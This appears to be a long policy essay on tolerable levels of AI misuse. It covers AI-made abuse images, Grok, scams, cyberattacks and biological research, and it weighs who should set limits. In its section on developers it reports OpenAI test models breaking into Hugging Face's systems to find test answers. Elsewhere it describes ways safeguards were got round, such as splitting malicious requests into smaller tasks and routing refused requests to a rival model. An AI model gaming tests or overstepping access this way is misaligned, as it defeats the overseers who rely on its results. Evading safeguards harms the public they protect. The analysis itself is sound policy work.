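The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to remove them. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that the charity's analysts assessed in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The total rose 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), so it must have been about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all still images. The number of still images therefore fell in 2025, but *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 of them in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The true numbers are certainly higher, because the charity can't see what offenders keep offline or share over encrypted networks.

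American figures, which come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearing house for suspected abuse images, are easier to misread. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 1.5 million reports linked to AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. But 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Amazon had been checking its AI training data, and Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, points out that none of the company's 380,000 reports from the first half of the year concerned an AI-generated image. Amazon says it deliberately set the scan to flag too much, which produced many false positives (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). The more informative figures are much smaller. Companies sent over 7,000 reports of users making or possessing AI-generated abuse images, and over 30,000 of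 users trying to make them.

The largest known episode involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, only about 100 of which can have shown children, so the 23,000 figure could easily be a fifth too high or too low. It also counted images of people in swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million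 sexualised images in eleven days*, so many of the 3 million may have been legal.

X restricted the feature on 14 January. The outcry also led EU lawmakers to agree on a ban in May (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The amended law entered into force on 27 July (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026), and the ban began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

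The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes one of the law's negotiators calling this an "outright ban", but companies don't have to guarantee that no such image ever appears. The version negotiators agreed in May applies to a company that sells a system for this purpose, or sells a general one without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). Such measures include safe prompt design and abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). So although the law treats no such image as acceptable, an occasional failure should not put a company with good safeguards in breach of it.

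Britain also punishes people who make models designed to produce abuse images of children, with up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The United States had no federal law explicitly banning these models as of March 2026, and one district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, according to IWF.

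Economists and people who refuse to weigh grave wrongs against the burden of preventing them should want almost the same policy on AI-made sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make a sexual image of a child, so blocking every such request barely affects honest users. Images of adults are slightly harder, because they are legal if the person consents and software can't detect consent. But a service loses little of value by refusing to undress any real person. Someone who follows Hampton would add that these images affront the person's dignity, and that no benefit to users could justify that.

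The two views differ on abuse images of children who don't exist. Some people argue that these images could satisfy offenders without hurting anyone, and an economist would want to know whether that is true. IWF says there is no evidence for it, and that offenders routinely train models on images of real victims. It also cites a Finnish charity's survey in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse images had made them think about seeking contact with children. The survey can't show that the images caused those thoughts, but it doesn't support the idea that generated images are a safe substitute. Someone who rejects any such trade-off wouldn't need better evidence to oppose the images, at least where the model was trained on real abuse.

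The timing of the EU ban suggests that visibility matters. Fake nude images had caused scandals at schools in Spain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024, but the EU acted only after Grok had posted millions of images where anyone could see them. Power explains the ban less well, because the victims were mostly women and girls with no special influence, while the chatbot belonged to one of the richest men in the world.

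Supporters of open limits would find the law incomplete, because it does not specify how often a reasonable safeguard may fail. A regulator could set a maximum failure rate in a standard test. Britain is preparing to let approved bodies such as the IWF test models, which would make it possible to check such a limit.

### Fraud and scams

Victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI, so crime surveys don't measure well how much fraud depends on it. The best evidence comes from individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 to each person. Users had to buy coins to keep talking after using up their allowance. Anthropic banned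 the accounts but does not estimate how much users lost.

Hardly any single message looked like part of a fraud. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and the payments happened elsewhere. Anthropic would have had to block a lot of harmless role-play to stop the scheme message by message. An economist would therefore let most such messages through and spend the money on finding suspicious accounts, much as police can catch a fraud gang by combining many small reports. App stores and payment companies may also be better placed to act, although this studio hid some features from the stores' reviewers.

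A developer that refuses to trade wrongs against cost cannot sell a tool for scams or announce a quota of them. That principle does not determine how many investigators the developer should hire, just as it does not determine how many detectives the police should assign to murders. Open limits are more useful, because frauds are common enough to count. A developer could publish an estimate of how many scams its models assist and tighten its checks when the number rises, as European payment companies must do with card fraud. The main safety frameworks set no such limit, which is consistent with Sutherland's point that small losses spread over thousands of people attract little attention.

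### Cyberattacks

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Like arrest counts, ban counts leave out offenders nobody noticed.

A few accounts can also cause most of the harm. In one case from Anthropic's report, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic thinks individuals can now run campaigns that needed a skilled team a year ago. The company selected its most notable cases and benefits from showing that it catches attackers, but it also reports failures. Claude refused nine out of ten of one user's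 openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the user split the work into smaller tasks.

For cyberattacks, the economists' answer depends on the target because, as with Fable 5, a wide safety margin is worthwhile only when an attack could do great damage. Ransomware has no legitimate use, so developers can block requests for it as strictly as they block requests for abuse images. For the large group of dual-use requests, a developer has to accept that some help will reach attackers. People who refuse to trade lives against money would be stricter about attacks on hospitals or power grids, which can kill, than about theft of customer records.

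The victims of cyberattacks include governments and large companies, which can get officials' attention. Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to the White House and got a response within a day or so. No official has recalled a model for helping to deceive people on dating apps. This difference fits the view that enforcement follows power, but it doesn't prove that influence was the cause, because cyberattacks can do far more damage than dating scams.

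An open limit could work for common attacks, which leave a record that a developer can learn from, but it would be much less reliable for something as rare as an attack on a national power grid.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research, three on viruses and two on venoms or toxins, that could have supported weapons development. The company does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Volz reported in the New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because vaccine work can require the same knowledge as weapons work. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

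The safeguards had mixed results. In one case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests about making a virus more dangerous, but the researchers' platform was set up to pass refused requests to a rival's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. In another case, the classifiers limited a researcher to the company's weakest models, which probably reduced the help considerably. The classifiers barely hindered the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts studying new compounds that could become medicines.

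Developers therefore combine several safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five: removing dangerous material from the training data, further training, monitoring, access controls, and tests before release. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel thinks the risks in the report are manageable because companies and governments are investing in safeguards. But the report covers only the cases that one company found.

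Near-zero tolerance is much harder to apply to dual-use science than to someone who openly asks for help with a weapon, because a scientific request may contain nothing that separates a permitted case from a forbidden one. People who refuse to weigh lives against cost can support a total ban on knowingly helping with mass murder and still let vetted scientists study dangerous viruses. An economist would support both policies if the possible death toll were large enough.

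Developers have built their strongest safeguards against an AI-assisted attack that nobody has yet seen, which the visibility view explains poorly. Fischhoff's work on dread explains it better, because few risks are as new, involuntary and potentially catastrophic as an engineered pandemic. Zeckhauser and Viscusi would ask whether that dread leads developers to spend too much on an unlikely event, and the answer depends on very uncertain estimates.

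### A billion requests a day

In this invented example, people send an AI service a billion requests a day. One in 100,000 is for help with a scam, and one in a billion is for help with a pandemic weapon. The safeguards stop 99% of each kind.

| | Scams | Pandemic weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 a day | 1 a day |
| Requests that get through | 100 a day | About 3.65 a year |
| Harm from each | $500 | A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths |
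| Expected harm a year | About $18 million | 365 deaths |

The safeguards also mistakenly block 0.1% of legitimate requests, or about a million a day. Suppose stricter safeguards would halve the number of harmful requests that get through but mistakenly block another million legitimate ones a day, and each mistake wastes $1 of someone's time. The extra mistakes would cost $365 million a year. For scams, the stricter safeguards would save about $9 million, far less than they cost. For weapons, they would save about 180 expected lives. At $3 million each, roughly the Home Office's figure for the harm of a homicide, those lives are worth about $550 million, so the stricter safeguards would pass the economists' test.

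The safeguard passes only because of the assumed 1 in 10,000 chance. At 1 in 100,000, the benefit would fall to $55 million and the safeguard would fail. No one has enough evidence to choose between those figures. Near-zero tolerance is much cheaper when a developer can confine it to a small subject, so the company could avoid much of the problem by checking only biology requests more strictly. If 5 million requests a day concern biology and the stricter check wrongly blocks 1% of them, it would stop 50,000 legitimate requests a day at a cost of about $18 million a year, and would be worthwhile on either estimate.

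An average describes the scams well. If they rose from 100 a day to 150, reports from victims and banks would probably soon reveal the change, and the company could respond. An average describes the pandemic risk poorly. The expected toll of 365 deaths a year is lower than the number of homicides in England and Wales, but about 2,739 years in every 2,740 would have no deaths, and the other would have a million.

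Ten years without a disaster would also be almost no evidence that the company's safeguards were adequate. In any decade, there is a 99.6% chance that no attack succeeds. If the true risk were ten times higher, that chance would still be about 96%.

HSE's limit for disasters was meant for situations like this. It sets a maximum chance of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that would kill 50 or more people. The invented service has a 1 in 2,740 chance each year of an event that would kill a million, so it would break the limit despite stopping 99% of attempts. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, the service could let through only about one such request every 10,000 years. No developer could demonstrate that by testing a classifier. The service would need other safeguards, such as withholding the most dangerous abilities from the public, and controls outside AI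 on the materials an attacker needs.

### How far the analogy with crime holds

Like other crime, much AI misuse is never discovered, and the recorded figures depend on how hard someone looks. Amazon's scan produced 1.1 million reports, but that doesn't mean it found 1.1 million offences. Similarly, clearer recording rules raised the number of recorded business robberies. But AI misuse also differs from other crime in several ways that affect how much of it a society should accept.

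AI misuse can grow very quickly, which lowers the acceptable rate for every kind of misuse. European payment companies may exceed their fraud limit for six months before they must act. At the rate estimated for Grok, it would have made about 50 million sexualised images in that time, so a limit for AI misuse would have to trigger a response within hours or days. A failure rate that sounds low can also be too high for a popular service, because it applies to so many requests.

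Most people also reach powerful models through a few companies, which can check each request before answering it. Police have no comparable way to prevent burglary. Checking requests lowers the marginal cost of prevention, so by the economists' rule less misuse should remain. But a company that reads everything reduces its users' privacy, and it still may not see the harm. The dating-app victims paid outside the conversations that Anthropic could examine, and some of the virologists reached Claude through a service that kept no record of their requests.

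Punishment deters AI misuse less well than it deters ordinary crime. A burglar who is likely to be arrested has a reason to stop, but an account ban is only a small setback for a determined user. The operator of the virologists' platform, for example, returned under new identities. Developers therefore have to rely more on blocking harmful requests than on deterring people from making them, unless they can identify offenders to the police.

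The limit on misuse should be lower when the harm can't be undone. Nobody can recall an abuse image once people have copied it. In a Canadian survey that IWF cites, nearly 70% of victims of such images constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them. A pandemic would be worse still, because it could spread far beyond the attacker's targets. The limit should therefore be close to zero for abuse images and weapons. This reason applies much less to fraud, since a bank can refund a stolen payment. Cyberattacks are mixed, because a company can restore its systems but can't undo the theft of its customers' records.

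Openly downloadable models weaken all these controls. Their developers can't see how people use them, block an account or withdraw the model. The US government got Fable 5 taken offline in a day, but it could not have recalled copies from millions of private computers. The IWF finds that committed offenders already prefer open models for making abuse images, and that some of their forums ban users who try cloud services, for fear of leaving a trace. Offenders would therefore still make much of this material even if commercial chatbots had perfect safeguards.

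That raises the amount of misuse a society will have to live with, but safeguards on popular services are still useful because many offenders use whatever is easiest. In the Spanish case, 11 boys were involved in making or sharing fake nude images of 20 girls, and in South Korea more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Grok's users made millions of images in days because they already had the tool at hand. Safeguards on services like this probably prevent a lot of abuse, even if they barely affect the dark-web forums.

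For weapons, the most important decision is whether to publish a model openly. A company that hosts a model can start cautiously and correct its mistakes, but one that publishes it has to be right the first time, so the acceptable risk should be lower for publishing. The case for strict rules on hosted models depends partly on how soon open ones catch up. The IWF cites estimates that open models are several months behind, so holding back a dangerous ability may gain only that much time for defences such as vaccines or software repairs.

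### Where the four views still disagree

All four views allow near-zero tolerance of abuse images, but for different reasons. The hardest disagreements are over dual-use biology. Economists would loosen safeguards if the lost medical research was worth more than the expected deaths, so they could approve of Anthropic's decision in August to block far fewer biology questions. Someone who refuses to trade lives for other benefits could accept that decision only by arguing that answering legitimate questions isn't complicity in murder. That argument weakens as a developer learns more about how often attackers ask the same questions.

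People who think enforcement follows power would look at who gets access. Vetting can reduce the risk, but it favours scientists at large, well-known institutions over a student or a small laboratory in a poor country. Anthropic also treats use from certain countries as a breach of its rules, whatever the research is for. These restrictions may be justified, but the people they disadvantage have little say in them, and the effect on those people doesn't show up in an average over a billion requests.

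Supporters of open limits can ask for a published number on fraud and check it against victims' losses. For the most serious harm, such as pandemic weapons, a number like 1 in 100 million a year would look strict, but nobody could tell whether a developer had met it. Supporters would have to settle for limits on things that outsiders can test, such as how long experts need to get past the safeguards, which are only indirect evidence of the risk. An economist might reply that even a poor estimate of the deaths is better than leaving them out of the decision.

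## Who should set the limit for AI misuse

For most AI misuse, the company that sells the model decides how much is too much. An industry body, a regulator, a legislature together with the courts, or the public through surveys and votes could decide instead. American officials and companies adopted several new arrangements in 2026, but none includes a public numerical limit on misuse.

### Developers, within rules they write themselves

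Developers know their models best and can act fastest, because they see the requests, test each model before release, and can change a classifier within days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also believes that good practice spreads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This is one executive's account of his rivals' motives, but standards could plausibly rise this way without a law.

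The main weakness of letting developers set the limit is that they earn money from a release while much of the harm falls on other people, as with McKenzie's lenders who ask too few questions. Boeing's assumptions about its own trim system before the 737 MAX crashes are a warning against relying on a company's judgement of its own product. Developers may also know less about what their models are doing than they seem to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to the test. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. No criminal was involved, but the delay suggests that a developer could also miss a break-in by a customer using its model.

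The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers decide in advance how much risk to accept. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign it commit to specifying what artificialintelligenceact.eu calls "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to using them when deciding whether to develop or sell a model. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says these criteria must be measurable and based on what models can do. Because companies set the criteria in advance, they can't quietly relax them when a launch is near.

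Suppose that in January one developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a mass attack, and another accepts only 1 in 100,000. (Real criteria would describe capabilities, but probabilities make the example simpler.) In June each estimates the annual risk from its new model at 1 in 5,000. Both have followed the code, but only the first may release its model. The code prevents the second developer from switching to 1 in 1,000 in June, but it doesn't specify which limit was right in January.

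The rules took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and recall them were due to begin a year later.

### Six companies and their auditors

An industry-wide standard would keep a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. But members may agree only to rules that none of them finds inconvenient, and companies outside the group can ignore the standard. British banks had a voluntary code on scam refunds, but the firms that held scammers' accounts rarely paid anything until a regulator made them.

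The nearest American equivalent is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire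 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the pledges were still voluntary in December.

The accord may do little about misuse even if every company keeps its word. The White House describes the controls as a way to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not obviously cover a customer who uses a model as designed to write messages for a dating scam. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and the announced dates don't include one for setting a common limit on harm. If each company writes its own minimum standard, a clean audit will show only that the company met the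 standard it chose.

### A threshold set in secret

A regulator gains nothing from a launch, can compare companies, and can change a limit without waiting for a new law. HSE's figures for tolerable risk at work are the obvious precedent. But regulators depend on companies for information, and may give in to pressure from them or from politicians.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people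 who use AI to break into computers.

This is a capability threshold, and crossing it leads only to an offer of early access. The order explicitly avoids creating a mandatory licence. The threshold also covers only cyberattacks, so a model's ability to help people make a biological virus or run a scam would not count towards it.

Companies seem to have influenced the order, much as businesses softened competition law in Sutherland's account. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Officials may also have decided independently that 90 days was too long.

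Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against the model Fable 5, even though the government had no licensing power. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) says the department had no clear process or standard of evidence. Anthropic might have been better off under a licensing law that told officials what they had to prove.

As with nuclear security plans, officials have a good reason to keep the test secret, since attackers could learn from it which abilities matter most. That is a weaker reason to hide how officials and companies work together. ARI (2026), which campaigns on AI policy, published a 9 September letter to Trump in which a coalition asked the government to release the voluntary framework created under the order. Officials could also publish the size of the harm they are trying to prevent without revealing any test questions.

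### Consent and expertise

Khlaaf and West object to letting AI companies choose the limit. Estimating a risk is a technical task, but deciding how much of it to accept is a judgement about values, on which engineers have no special authority. For example, Starr thought some people would consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same.

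Khlaaf and West argue that in the United States, elected representatives, regulators and experts settled the limits for hazards such as nuclear power through broad public deliberation, even during the Cold War. AI companies now choose their own limits and cite a race with China as a reason to move quickly. Following Starr, Khlaaf and West see technical experts making such decisions themselves as a sign of autocracy.

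Khlaaf and West describe the older industries a little too favorably. Starr inferred the public's consent without asking anyone, and aviation regulators set their target partly by a convenient assumption. Britain had chemical plants long before HSE published a tolerable level of risk. Still, in the aviation and British cases, the manufacturer did not have the final say on the limit. Khlaaf and West also write mainly about military AI, where the government is the buyer and can refuse an unsafe system. The case for public consent may be even stronger for misuse, because the victim of an AI-assisted scam never chose to deal with the developer.

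The usual reply is that governments don't yet know enough to set the limit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's most radical effects had not yet appeared and nobody knew what form they would take, so good rules were hard to design even for people who wanted them. He added that Congress can take several years to act, and AI may change completely in that time. Governments' record partly supports this view. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU announced at the 2024 Seoul summit that they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before a summit in France. Khlaaf and West (2025) found that legislatures and other rule-making bodies had still not agreed on how much risk was tolerable.

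But developers can't estimate these risks well either. Raman and colleagues accept that the uncertainty is very large and still recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds, with margins of safety. A legislature could decide that a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of 50 deaths is too high without knowing how a classifier works, though it would need experts to find out whether a particular model exceeded that limit. The shortage of knowledge is therefore a strong reason to give regulators skilled staff and access to models, but it does little to justify letting companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

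### Anthropic's draft bill

A legislature can bind every company, and voters can remove its members. Courts make officials produce evidence and hear the company's answer, which did not happen before the Fable 5 order. But laws are slow to make and hard to adjust. Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from the Delaney clause.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case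 in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

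The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode complains that the draft includes no matching duty to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The court would presumably hear about that harm when it decided whether there was an imminent risk. But the burden of proof would still fall on those who want the model blocked, whereas in British safety law an employer who leaves out a precaution has to prove that it would have cost too much.

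The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the number of deaths. The invented AI service with a 1 in 2,740 chance each year of contributing to a million deaths has an expected toll of 365 deaths a year, far above 50. But a judge could reasonably say that an event expected once in 2,740 years is not imminent. Ordinary fraud would not qualify however much money victims lost, because it is not one of the three listed dangers.

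Anthropic had reason to want a demanding procedure after the Fable 5 order. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company's draft bill put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz replied that a company that opens with a weak bill shows what it would settle for. Cimino also promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough".

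Six weeks later Amodei proposed something much stricter. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company is enough to endanger the public.

| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
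| Who tests models | Registered evaluators, with no licence | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| Who may block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What justifies blocking | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | An unacceptable risk to the public |
| What the government may block | Release or use | Commercial release, and also training and use inside the company |

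The November version addresses Bullock's objection and removes the need to prove imminence in court. It also replaces a number with the word "unacceptable", so whoever ran the administrative process would in effect set the limit. It is a set of principles rather than a bill, and its prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

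### Making developers pay afterwards

Courts could make developers pay for the harm after it happens, as an alternative to setting a limit in advance. Under ordinary American negligence law, a victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Porcaro would treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris into a neighbour's house however careful the crew is. Courts hold blasters strictly liable, meaning they pay for the damage whatever precautions they took. If the same rule applied to AI, judges would not have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard in a field that changes every few months.

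The economic argument for making developers liable is that it could correct the problem McKenzie found in lenders. A developer that expects to pay for every $500 scam its model assists will spend up to $500 to prevent one. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could share liability, with the victim able to claim the full amount from either. The victim could then recover the money from the company if the scammer has disappeared. Britain similarly requires payment firms to refund victims of bank-transfer scams, which seems to have made the firms more careful.

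Victims of misuse would still find it hard to sue. A fraud victim would have to show that the offender used an AI model and which company made it. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally applied this kind of liability to injuries and damaged property, not to stolen data or lost savings. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may also block too much, as banks did under the money-laundering rules.

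Liability works worst for the largest harms, because no company could pay for them. At $3 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $3 trillion. If the chance of that is 1 in 2,740 a year, removing the risk would be worth up to about $1.1 billion a year. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is about $365 million a year. For a company worth $30 billion, it is about $11 million. Liability would therefore give the smaller company almost no reason to spend more than that on safeguards, although its model could kill just as many people. Becker faced the same problem with offenders who can't pay their fines, and proposed prison for them. For AI developers, the alternatives are compulsory insurance, which would cover only part of such a loss, or a limit that applies before the harm occurs.

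### Asking the public

The people who would bear a risk have a strong claim to decide how much of it is acceptable. They have sometimes overruled the experts, as when a public outcry led Congress to block a ban on saccharin in 1977. But the public rarely specifies how much risk it would accept. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters in the 2026 midterm elections signaled that they are "unhappy about AI". Those voters might want a ban on certain models, or they might only want fewer scam calls.

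Surveys can ask for something more exact. Fischhoff asked people how many times safer an activity would have to be before they would accept it, and the same question would work for AI misuse. His survey and its 2013 repeat were small and covered older hazards, so they can't supply a limit for AI. Answers from a new survey might also be hard to use, as the 2013 answers about handguns were.

The wording of a survey would also strongly affect the answers. In the earlier invented example, safeguards stop 99% of requests for help with scams, and 100 such requests get through every day. People told only the percentage would probably be more content with the service than people told only the daily number. A careful survey would give some participants one figure and some the other, tell everyone how many honest requests the safeguards block, and compare the two groups' answers. If the answers differed,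 a regulator could not treat either one as the public's limit.

Even a well-designed survey may give little or no weight to the people who suffer most. If 1% of adults have been victims of fake sexual images, a representative sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and their answers would barely change the average. Children and people in other countries would not take part, even though American companies sell their models worldwide.

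Domino and Weedon make a related objection based on human rights. They argue that lists of AI risks reflect choices about what to name and measure, and that the institutions making those choices have their own interests. When companies and officials treat risk as a technical property of a model, they tend to concentrate on better safeguards and neglect who is accountable and what the victims are owed. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, the discussion was mostly about capabilities and thresholds. The objection doesn't settle what limit a regulator should choose, but it suggests that victims should help choose it and have some remedy when it fails, and that a majority should not be able to vote away protection against the gravest wrongs, as Hampton would also insist.

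### What evidence would help to choose

The auditors due to start work under the White House accord could provide the first useful comparison between what companies have published about their own safeguards and what outsiders find. Leaving more of the decision to developers would look reasonable if the auditors mostly confirm the companies' accounts, but not if they find many unreported failures. The result would mean little if each company picked a friendly auditor. To test for this, two auditors could examine the same model, one chosen by the company and one assigned by the government. A large difference between their findings would support Bullock's case for licensing.

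Researchers could also test who understands the risk best. Before a release, the developer, a government testing body and an independent group could each forecast how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find in the three months after it. If the government's forecasts were as good as the developer's, the claim that regulators lack the knowledge would be much weaker. The European code allows another test, because companies that sign it must set their criteria in advance. If they sometimes hold back a profitable model under those criteria, self-chosen limits have some effect. If no model ever fails them, either every model was safe or the limits were too loose, and outsiders would need the test results to tell which.

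Evidence that liability works would be a change in behaviour like the one Frontier Economics found among British payment firms. Such evidence will be harder to find for AI because a developer usually offers the same model across the United States. If one state adopted strict liability, safeguards might improve everywhere, leaving no other state for comparison.

This evidence will come sooner for fraud than for pandemic weapons. A country could try one arrangement for fraud for a few years, count the losses and switch to another. For a rare catastrophe, the choice of arrangement has to depend more on whether the people setting the limit profit from a loose one and whether outsiders can check their estimates.
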